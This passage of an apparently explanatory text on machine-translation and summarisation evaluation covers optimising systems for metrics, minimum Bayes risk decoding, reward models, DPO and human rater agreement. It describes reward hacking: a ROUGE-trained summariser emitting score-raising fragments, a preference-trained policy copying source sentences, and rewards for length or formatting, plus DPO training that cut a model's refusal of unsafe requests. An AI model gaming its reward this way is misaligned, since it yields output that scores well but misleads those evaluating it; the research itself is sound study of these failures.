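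The team also ran TransRubric with two other models and compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. Translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce a standard. TransRubric agreed with the standard on 59.9 per cent of pairs, while the annotators averaged 54.7 per cent, though three of them did better than TransRubric. The comparison if anything favoured the annotators, because their own scores went into the standard.

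TransRubric's scores also varied much less than the annotators' scores. Ten runs on the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points among the ten annotators. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the runs repeated the same judge while the annotators were ten different people. Consistent scores can also be wrong, since a judge could overlook a missing "not" in every run.

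## What happens when systems are optimised for a metric

Developers also use metrics to produce text. They can train a model to score higher on a metric, or have the model write many versions of a text and keep the one that scores best. In both cases, the metric influences the text it is later used to evaluate, which can weaken its agreement with human raters.

### Why selection weakens agreement

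Suppose a metric's score for a translation is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. On ordinary translations, the score correlates with quality at 0.71. A developer generates 100 translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen translations average about 3.5 points above the mean in score but only about 1.8 points in quality. The rest of the gain is error, because a translation is more likely to be chosen if its error raises its score.

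Selection still improves the text in this example, although the metric exaggerates the improvement. But selection can make the text worse if the metric has rare, severe errors. Suppose one translation in 1,000 is nonsense that gets the metric's highest score. A study of 500 ordinary translations will probably include none of these, so the metric's correlation with human judgment will look fine. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates for each sentence will get nonsense for about 63 per cent of sentences.

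### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

Next-token loss treats a good paraphrase of the reference as an error, and it never tests the model on its own output. Reinforcement learning on a metric addresses both problems, at least in part. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser this way. For each article, the model writes two summaries. It draws the tokens of the first, s, at random from its own probabilities, and it writes the second, b, by always taking the most probable token. A program scores both against the reference with ROUGE-L, which gives the rewards r(s) and r(b). Training then minimises

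(r(b) − r(s)) × Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, article)

If s scores 0.45 and b scores 0.40, the first factor is −0.05, so training lowers the total by making the tokens of s more probable. If s scores below b, training makes them less probable. All the tokens in a summary share one reward, so a clumsy phrase in a high-scoring summary becomes more likely too.

Wu and colleagues had used a similar method for translation in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). BLEU works badly on single sentences, so they used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides by the total number of such runs in whichever text is longer. Against the reference "The drug did not improve symptoms", the false "The drug did improve symptoms" gets 0.50 and the correct "The drug did not relieve symptoms" gets 0.61. The paraphrase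 "Patients felt no better on the medicine" gets only 0.05, so this reward would discourage a model from translating freely.

Human raters compared the results for English to French on 500 sentences, using a scale from 0 to 6.

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
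| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

When Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a translation system on BLEU, its BLEU score rose by 0.81 points but its human rating did not rise. They mention that BLEU may not match perceived quality, that the sample was small, and that raters may not notice so small a gain. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, the human rating rose by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise the rating by 0.14, which a test on 500 sentences could miss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on BLEU is useless, though the team was doubtful enough afterwards to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on Google's production data.

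Some of the BLEU gain was also available without reinforcement learning, by correcting beam search's preference for short and incomplete translations. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 1.7 points with plain beam search, but by only 0.8 with the best settings for this correction.

The summarisation result is much clearer. Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of their model on news articles. For 100 articles, five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important points.

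| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE scores had the lowest human ratings. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button starts well but turns into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the model trained on next-token loss scored 41.6. The words "Lewis Hamilton has" also appear in the reference summary, so the fragment raises the score without giving the reader any information. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly all the summaries ran to the maximum length, and many stopped abruptly.

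Adding next-token loss to the reward removed the damage, since a model that predicts human summaries well gives such fragments a low probability. The addition also reduced the gain in the metric, from 3.6 ROUGE-L points to 1.4. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly suggests that a model trained on ROUGE may lose what it had learned from next-token loss. Google's team had also kept some next-token loss in its training, which may be why its raters saw no harm.

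Changing the reward can change which metric a summariser does well on, but that doesn't settle which summaries are best. In *Semantic Extractor-Paraphraser based Abstractive Summarization* (2021), two summarisers, one trained on ROUGE and the other on a measure of similarity in meaning, each did better on the metric it was trained on. Human ratings can help decide between rewards in such cases. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), people rated summaries from a system trained with a reward learned from human judgments above those from one trained with ROUGE.

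### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses the metric each time the model writes. The model first draws N candidate translations, y₁ to y_N, at random from its distribution. A metric u then scores each candidate against all the others, treating them as references. The system outputs the candidate h with the highest average score,

(1/N) × Σⱼ u(h, yⱼ)

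A translation that resembles many of the model's other attempts is probably close to what a human translator would write, provided the model is good.

The table uses ROUGE-1 to compare four candidates for a sentence that means "The drug did not improve symptoms". It leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would raise all the totals equally.

| Candidate | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
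|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The drug did not improve symptoms | – | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| B: The drug did improve symptoms | 0.91 | – | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| C: The drug did not relieve symptoms | 0.83 | 0.73 | – | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| D: The medicine brought no relief | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | – | 0.19 |

MBR picks A, which is correct, but B, which is false, comes second. If C were "The drug did improve the symptoms", half the candidates would lack the negation, and B would win with 0.67 against A's 0.64. A metric that detected the missing "not" would narrow B's lead, but MBR would still favour any mistake that most of the candidates share.

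### Expert ratings of MBR translations

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 candidate translations per sentence, which meant a million comparisons for each sentence. They tried several metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained on WMT's human ratings to compare a translation with a reference. Professional translators then marked errors using MQM. In the English–German results below, a lower penalty is better.

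| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT 0.2 | Log probability | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

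Experts rated translations optimised for either version of BLEURT significantly better than those from beam search, so optimising for a metric can improve text in human judgment. With version 0.2, major errors from words that did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98. BLEU would not have shown this improvement, since it dropped by almost nine points. The metrics that match words or their meanings favour the most common wording, because it resembles the largest number of other candidates. BLEURT can give a high score to a rarer but better choice, which is why the translations it selected had much lower probabilities.

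But BLEURT also overestimated the improvement. Version 0.2 scored the translations it had selected above the second human translation, although the experts gave the human translation less than a quarter of the penalty they gave BLEURT's selections.

When Freitag and colleagues used MBR decoding with BLEURT on a smaller translation model, the BLEURT 0.2 score rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. With the larger model, the ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. The smaller model produces poorer candidates, and MBR also uses these candidates as references for scoring one another.

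Selecting translations with reference-free metrics gave worse results than beam search, even with the larger model. Freitag and colleagues scored each candidate against the source alone and kept the best, using two early versions of COMET that need no reference. The chosen translations were rated 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some had nothing to do with the source. MBR gives such a candidate a low score because it differs from the other candidates, but a reference-free metric has only the source to compare it with. To prepare for this problem, the developers of BLEURT 0.2 had included random pairs of sentences in its training data, so that it would learn to score very bad translations.

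### Related metrics, related errors

An obvious precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early version of Google's language model, write 128 translations of each source text. They then used many metrics to select from these and compared the results with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The table shows one case, selection of the translation that scored best on MetricX-QE, a version of MetricX that needs no reference translation. Scores are averaged over 14 language pairs.

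| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | Selected by MetricX-QE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 | Better |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 | Better |
| xCOMET XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 | Better |
| COMETKiwi-23 XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 | Better |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 | Worse |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 | Worse |

Professional raters marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs and judged these translations worse than the greedy ones. A developer who selected translations with MetricX-QE and checked them with xCOMET or COMETKiwi would have reported an improvement. The drop in chrF matches the raters' judgment, but overlap scores also fell in 2021 when using BLEURT improved translations, so chrF is not a reliable check either.

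In the human evaluation, no single metric generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases the selected translations were significantly worse for a particular language pair. In one example, a seller has not yet shipped an item but can do so in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX or xCOMET XXL chose a fluent translation saying the item was out of stock. MetricX does not use the source in MBR, so it can give high scores to translations with an error that many candidates share, as in the example of the missing "not".

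These results conflict with those from 2021 and with several later human evaluations that favoured MBR. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older gains came mostly from fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them to the human references in all six language pairs. Selection could add little fluency, and it made the translations less accurate in most language pairs. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by repeating the experiment with an older model. Only one rater judged each translation, though the same rater judged all the translations of a given source.

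Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Translations chosen by an ensemble of neural and overlap metrics were significantly better than greedy decoding overall, and had the best human score in five of the six language pairs. Averaging helps because the metrics rarely all make the same error. In the invented example at the start of this section, averaging four metrics with independent errors would raise the true gain from 1.8 to 2.2 points and cut the exaggeration from 1.8 to 0.6. The benefit is smaller with real metrics because they share some errors, since many were trained on the same WMT ratings.

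### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where developers tune and evaluate a system with the same metric or a related one. The interference is direct when they use the metric to choose the system's outputs, as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and indirect when they use it in training, for instance to select the training examples.

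To study the indirect kind, they trained a small model on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores from COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. In English to Chinese translation, each of these metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But most of the other metrics, including BLEU, scored all three of these models above the one trained on random examples. The metrics could therefore be used to tell that filtering had helped, but were unreliable for deciding which filter was best.

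Direct interference was stronger. For English to Chinese, MBR with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score of Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, from 87.2 to 88.4, but lowered its chrF score from 43.2 to 39.8. A COMET-22 gap of that size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one more than 90 per cent of the time, which Pombal and colleagues consider too optimistic here. The two metrics moved in the same direction in about 63 per cent of segments. In most of the rest, about a third of all segments, COMET-22 rose and chrF fell.

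LLM judges show the same bias. Pombal and colleagues used two of them, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR in Chinese-to-English translation. Selection with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 on a five-point scale, while COMET-22 fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Selection with InstructScore had a similar effect, and each judge also scored the other's selections slightly above the greedy translations. No human rated these translations, so they may not be worse, but a gain that appears only in the judges' scores is poor evidence that they are better.

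Human evidence comes from the 2024 WMT round, where a larger Tower-v2 used MBR with COMET-22. It ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The organisers had not used COMET-22 for the automatic ranking. According to *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), they averaged a version of MetricX and one of COMETKiwi, choosing two metrics with different underlying networks to limit bias. This did not prevent the automatic ranking from disagreeing with the human ratings.

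Pombal and colleagues used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric agreed with human ratings when comparing Tower-v2 with other systems. COMET-22 scored 0.828 and MetricX 0.822, so switching to another neural metric did not help. chrF scored only 0.596. Against only GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, COMET-22 fell to 0.678 and chrF to 0.456. An overlap metric is therefore not necessarily a dependable substitute when a system has been tuned on a different metric.

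Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. They trained a program on translations made without MBR to predict COMET-22 from several other metrics, then used its predictions in place of the tuned system's real scores. This removes the excess when a translation's COMET-22 score is higher than its other scores would predict. Agreement among the strong systems rose only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685. The other metrics are also somewhat inflated, which limits how much bias this method can remove.

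### Tuned systems in the 2025 round

Many translation systems at WMT in 2025 may have used such methods. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organisers warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to select among candidates. They also used automatic metrics to choose which systems human raters would evaluate, so systems tuned to metrics had a better chance of entering the data used to test the metrics.

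When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers might have tuned on metrics, COMET-22 and at least one other metric agreed more with raters. Agreement here is soft pairwise accuracy, averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand, which reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
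| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B as a judge | 0.568 | 0.478 |
| UvA-MT | 0.466 | 0.374 |

chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrinks from 0.080 to 0.016, so metric tuning could account for about four-fifths of it. Other metrics in the COMET family improved too, as one would expect if tuned systems had inflated their scores. The largest gain in the table is sentinel-cand's, although developers had little reason to tune on a control that ignores the source. It has the same underlying network as COMET-22 and also learned from WMT ratings. Systems tuned on COMET may therefore write in a style that sentinel-cand overrates as well, much as selection with MetricX-QE raised xCOMET.

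The size of the effect is uncertain. Command R7B and UvA-MT each lost about 0.09, more than COMET-22 gained, and tuning on metrics does not obviously explain their losses. Lavie and colleagues had to judge from the type of system whether its developers were likely to have tuned it on metrics. In a cleaner test, raters would compare versions of each system with and without the tuning.

Even if the analysis is right, it explains only why learned metrics fell behind. BLEU and chrF scored almost the same with and without the tuned systems, so tuning did not raise their agreement with raters. Their good results must have other causes, perhaps the wide range of quality or the use of chrF to select the texts. Tuning also does not explain the low score of COMETKiwi, which was still 0.235 behind chrF without the tuned systems. The analysis did not cover single segments, where chrF also had a small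 lead over COMET-22.

BLEU and chrF have probably stayed stable because developers now tune on other metrics. In the 2005 NIST evaluation, for which most developers tuned on BLEU, the metric underrated the judges' favourite entry. If the 2025 results led developers to tune on BLEU or chrF again, those metrics would probably agree less with human judgment.

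## Reward models learned from human preferences

Reward models learn from people's choices between responses and need no reference. Developers build them so that they can train a language model, called the policy, to write responses with high rewards. In an influential test from 2020, this training produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written references, while summaries from a much larger model trained on next-token loss alone fell short of the references.

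### From choices to a score

For each prompt, a person reads two responses and picks the better one. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Its developers replace the last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single number, the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the rewards of two responses into a predicted choice:

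P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will choose each one 50 per cent of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the response with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the response that the person chose. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if they chose the other, so most of the correction comes from pairs that the model gets wrong.

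The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so two terrible answers to one question can have the same rewards as two excellent answers to another. The formula also treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared score. If 60 per cent of raters choose A because it is brief and 40 per cent choose B because it is thorough, the model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of A. It would learn the same gap if every rater found the choice difficult and had a 60 per cent chance of choosing A.

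### Training the policy

The policy learns from the rewards by reinforcement learning. To stop it from drifting too far from the model it started as, developers subtract a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05, a response whose log probability has risen by 20 loses one point of reward. The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It has much the same effect as the next-token loss that Paulus and colleagues added to their ROUGE reward.

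The penalty limits drift but does not correct errors in the reward. The policy with the highest average R has a known formula,

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0.05, overrating a response by only 0.1 would make it 7.4 times as probable, relative to the others, as it should be. In practice training usually stops well before the policy reaches this optimum.

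The reward applies to the whole response, but training can only change the probabilities of individual tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a contradiction in the standard method. Training subtracts the penalty at each token and adds the reward at the last one. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then needs a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. A token gets more credit if this prediction rises after it, so a false word in a good summary loses credit only if the prediction falls after that word.

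*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) proposes a new method for dividing credit for a reward among the tokens of a response. It also describes an earlier method, which uses the reward model to score the response up to each token and credits that token with the change in score.

### Raters who rewarded copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied this method to a version of GPT-2. Raters chose the best of four texts rather than the better of two. The first task was to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. With only 5,000 choices as training data, the method produced text that raters preferred 77 per cent of the time to text from a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score.

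The team then collected 60,000 choices for each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. The table shows how often raters preferred the policy's summary to three alternatives.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

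The policy had a 96 per cent win rate against human writers, but it was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. It was selective, skipping openings such as "hello", but raters still preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's output.

Copying is an easy way to keep a summary accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. For the model trained on human preferences, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on references. Raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. According to the researchers, this does not explain why raters preferred copied text to the references. They suspect that some raters mainly checked for copied sentences because that is quick. On Reddit,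 the researchers agreed with the raters' choice among four summaries only 46 per cent of the time, while they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time.

The reward model had therefore learned the raters' choices well enough, and the policy had obtained the reward. The problem was the choices themselves, so collecting more of them would not have helped.

### The 2020 comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models and supervised the raters much more closely. They trained the raters, paid them by the hour rather than by the pair, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. On one set of pairs, the raters agreed with the researchers 77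 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent agreement among the researchers themselves.

The posts came from Reddit, and about two-thirds of them concerned relationships. The person who wrote each post had also written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which served as the reference. The team first trained all the models on these references with next-token loss. It then collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, retraining the reward model on all the comparisons so far and adding summaries from the newer policies to the next batch.

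Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only on the references, 43 per cent of the time, and those of a policy with 6.7 billion parameters about 70 per cent of the time.

The policies also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts a rater's choice from the writer of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. The larger policy's win rate fell by about 5 points, to 65 per cent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the same-size model trained only on reference summaries.

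The policy, trained only on Reddit posts, also did well on news articles. Raters gave its summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the Reddit model without preference training. A model of the same size trained on news references got 5.40, and its summaries were about 70 per cent longer.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the training signal. The policies benefited from thousands of hours of raters' work, while the other models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford a fairer comparison, in which raters would have spent equal time writing good summaries for the other models to learn from. Their results show that adding human choices helped a great deal, but not that choosing between summaries is a better use of raters' time than writing them.

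They also help explain the copying in 2019. On news, the 2020 raters, who were more closely supervised, again preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. The 2019 raters may therefore have been partly right about news. On Reddit, however, they had preferred the opening sentences to the reference for 97 per cent of posts, whereas the 2020 raters rated simple extracts poorly.

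### Reward models compared with ROUGE

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well several scores predicted which of two summaries a rater would choose. Random guessing would be right half the time. Each column uses pairs of summaries written by one model.

| Predictor | 1.3B model, references only | 6.7B model, references only | 6.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
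| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log probability from the 6.7B model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Greater length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The larger reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did. ROUGE was barely better than guessing on the first two sets of pairs and no better on the policy's summaries. Log probability did even worse on the policy's summaries, partly because it scored the shorter summary higher in about 70 per cent of pairs. The reward model was also less accurate on these summaries. Raters agreed less with one another on them, so the pairs were probably harder, but training the policy on the reward may also have made the reward model less reliable.

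The reward model was again a better target than ROUGE. The team generated up to 2,048 summaries of each post with the 1.3B model and kept the one that scored highest, either by reward or by ROUGE. Human ratings peaked at fewer candidates when ROUGE made the selection, and the peak was substantially lower than with the reward model. Optimizing either score too much eventually made the summaries worse.

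The reward model was also sensitive to meaning. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B reward model gave the original the higher score 97 per cent of the time. ROUGE-1 cannot detect a simple exchange of two names, because the word counts stay the same. But a reversal of meaning did not always change the reward much. In one example, a rater corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", and the reward rose by 0.64. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an increase of that size predicts that only about 65 per cent of raters would prefer the correct version.

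### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on human choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is an implicit reward that a program can calculate from the policy and the starting model alone. It is also a sum over the tokens of the response:

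implicit reward = β × Σ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss to adjust the policy until its implicit rewards fit people's choices. Like next-token loss, it acts on token probabilities, but next-token loss raises the probability of one text, while DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts, measured relative to the starting model.

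On the same Reddit task, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's beat them 57 per cent of the time. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. Both policies started from the same model, so DPO's simplicity did not reduce quality here, though other tasks might give a different result.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

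DPO's loss can fall even when the policy becomes less likely to write the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response is "The drug did not improve symptoms" and the rejected one is "The drug did improve symptoms". After "The drug did", the starting model gives "not" a probability of 0.3 and "improve" 0.2. The table compares two possible results of training with β at 0.1, assuming all later probabilities stay the same.

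| | Both change as intended | Both fall |
|---|---|---|
| New probability of "not" | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| New probability of "improve" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Log ratio, preferred response | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Log ratio, rejected response | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| DPO loss | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The second result has the lower loss, even though the policy is now half as likely to write "not". The policy gives a probability of 0.84 to other words, and the loss does not depend on whether those words are any good.

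Training a model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can reverse a model's answers. The researchers trained small models on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other. The difference between their representations may have little to do with refusal, and training the model along that difference can raise the probability of an unrelated or opposite word.

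The same thing happened in a more realistic test than training on one question. Razin and colleagues used pairs of responses to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses, by a measure based on the model's representations, prevented the fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also affects responses outside the training set, and notes that preference datasets often contain pairs of similar responses because several language models answer the same prompt.

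A fall in the probability of preferred responses is not always harmful, since the probability may go to equally good paraphrases. Some decline is also expected. The log ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's cannot be above zero when averaged over text drawn from the starting model. Developers often train the starting model on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble its own text and tend to lose probability once the policy changes.

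The token-level form also affects how accurately the implicit reward scores new text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, because raising the reward of one wording may not raise that of another with the same meaning. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better, so their weakness is specific to wording, much like that of overlap metrics.

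### Shortcuts in preference pairs

Preference training can also teach a policy to recognise who wrote a response instead of whether it is good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to make DPO data. A larger and a smaller model answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as the preferred one, with no human or LLM judge. Suppose a harmless habit, such as using bullet points, appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and p₂ of the smaller one's. A program that looks only at this habit then identifies the "preferred" answer with accuracy

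½ + ½ × | p₁ − p₂ |

If the shares are 80 and 30 per cent, the accuracy is 75 per cent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce that accuracy.

Such differences were common in the data. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82 per cent of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B. In a dataset of answers from many models, where an LLM judge picked the better one, the chosen answer was longer in 55 per cent of pairs. Two OLMo models differed little in length, but their answers could often be told apart by formatting. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting features scored 83 and 100 per cent at separating preferred from rejected answers for the two model pairs examined, where guessing would score 50.

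During training, policies ranked about 27 per cent more pairs correctly with data from two models than with the judged dataset, but they improved less on tests of instruction following, mathematics and other skills. The judged data raised OLMo2-1B's average test score by 4.8 points, while data from two models lowered it by 0.1. Because the two kinds of data also differ in how they assign preferences, Curci and colleagues also tried data from nine models without a judge. This gave better results than data from two models for three of the four policies, but much worse results than the judged data. Shortcuts are therefore probably part of the problem, though nobody removed them directly to measure their effect.

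No person chose between these responses. Human choices would weaken the shortcut, because the larger model would sometimes lose, but they would not necessarily remove it. If people judged only content and preferred the larger model's answer 80 per cent of the time, bullet points would still predict 65 per cent of their choices in the example above. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward bullet points.

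### Old faults in the new signal

Human preferences correct several weaknesses of next-token loss and word overlap, but a separate reward model corrects more of them than DPO does.

| Fault of the older signals | Does a separate reward model correct it? | Does DPO correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| A good paraphrase of the reference scores badly | Mostly, since it needs no reference | Partly, but exact wording still matters more |
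| A missing "not" counts no more than a missing "the" | Yes, if raters notice and the model learns the difference | Yes, on the same conditions, but the correction can go to the wrong words |
| The model copies its writers' mistakes | Yes, where raters can recognise better text | Yes, where raters can recognise better text |
| Training never tests the model's own writing | Yes, through reinforcement learning | Not if other models wrote the pairs |
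| The score rewards features that merely accompany quality | No | No |

The last row describes the weakness that reward models share with COMET and other learned metrics. A policy can produce text that has much more of such a feature than any text the raters saw.

Reward models do have one advantage over ROUGE here, because developers can show raters the policy's new text and retrain the reward model on their choices. Ziegler and colleagues did this throughout training, and for about two-thirds of the texts, raters preferred the resulting policy's output to that of a policy trained only on early choices. But this was also the policy that copied whole sentences. The raters kept choosing copied text, so each round of retraining reinforced the copying.

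## How far human raters agree, and what sways them

Researchers test metrics against people's ratings and train reward models on people's choices, so faults in those judgments affect both. Raters often disagree about single texts, but averaging many ratings cancels much of the disagreement. Averaging does not help when most raters make the same mistake, such as trusting an answer because it sounds confident.

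### Professional translators and crowd workers

The ranking of translation systems can depend on who rates them. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 WMT round. They compared ten versions of each text, including two human translations for Chinese–English and three for English–German. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect, and other professionals marked errors using MQM. The table compares the resulting ranks of some Chinese–English translations with WMT's original ranking.

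| Translation | WMT's raters | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

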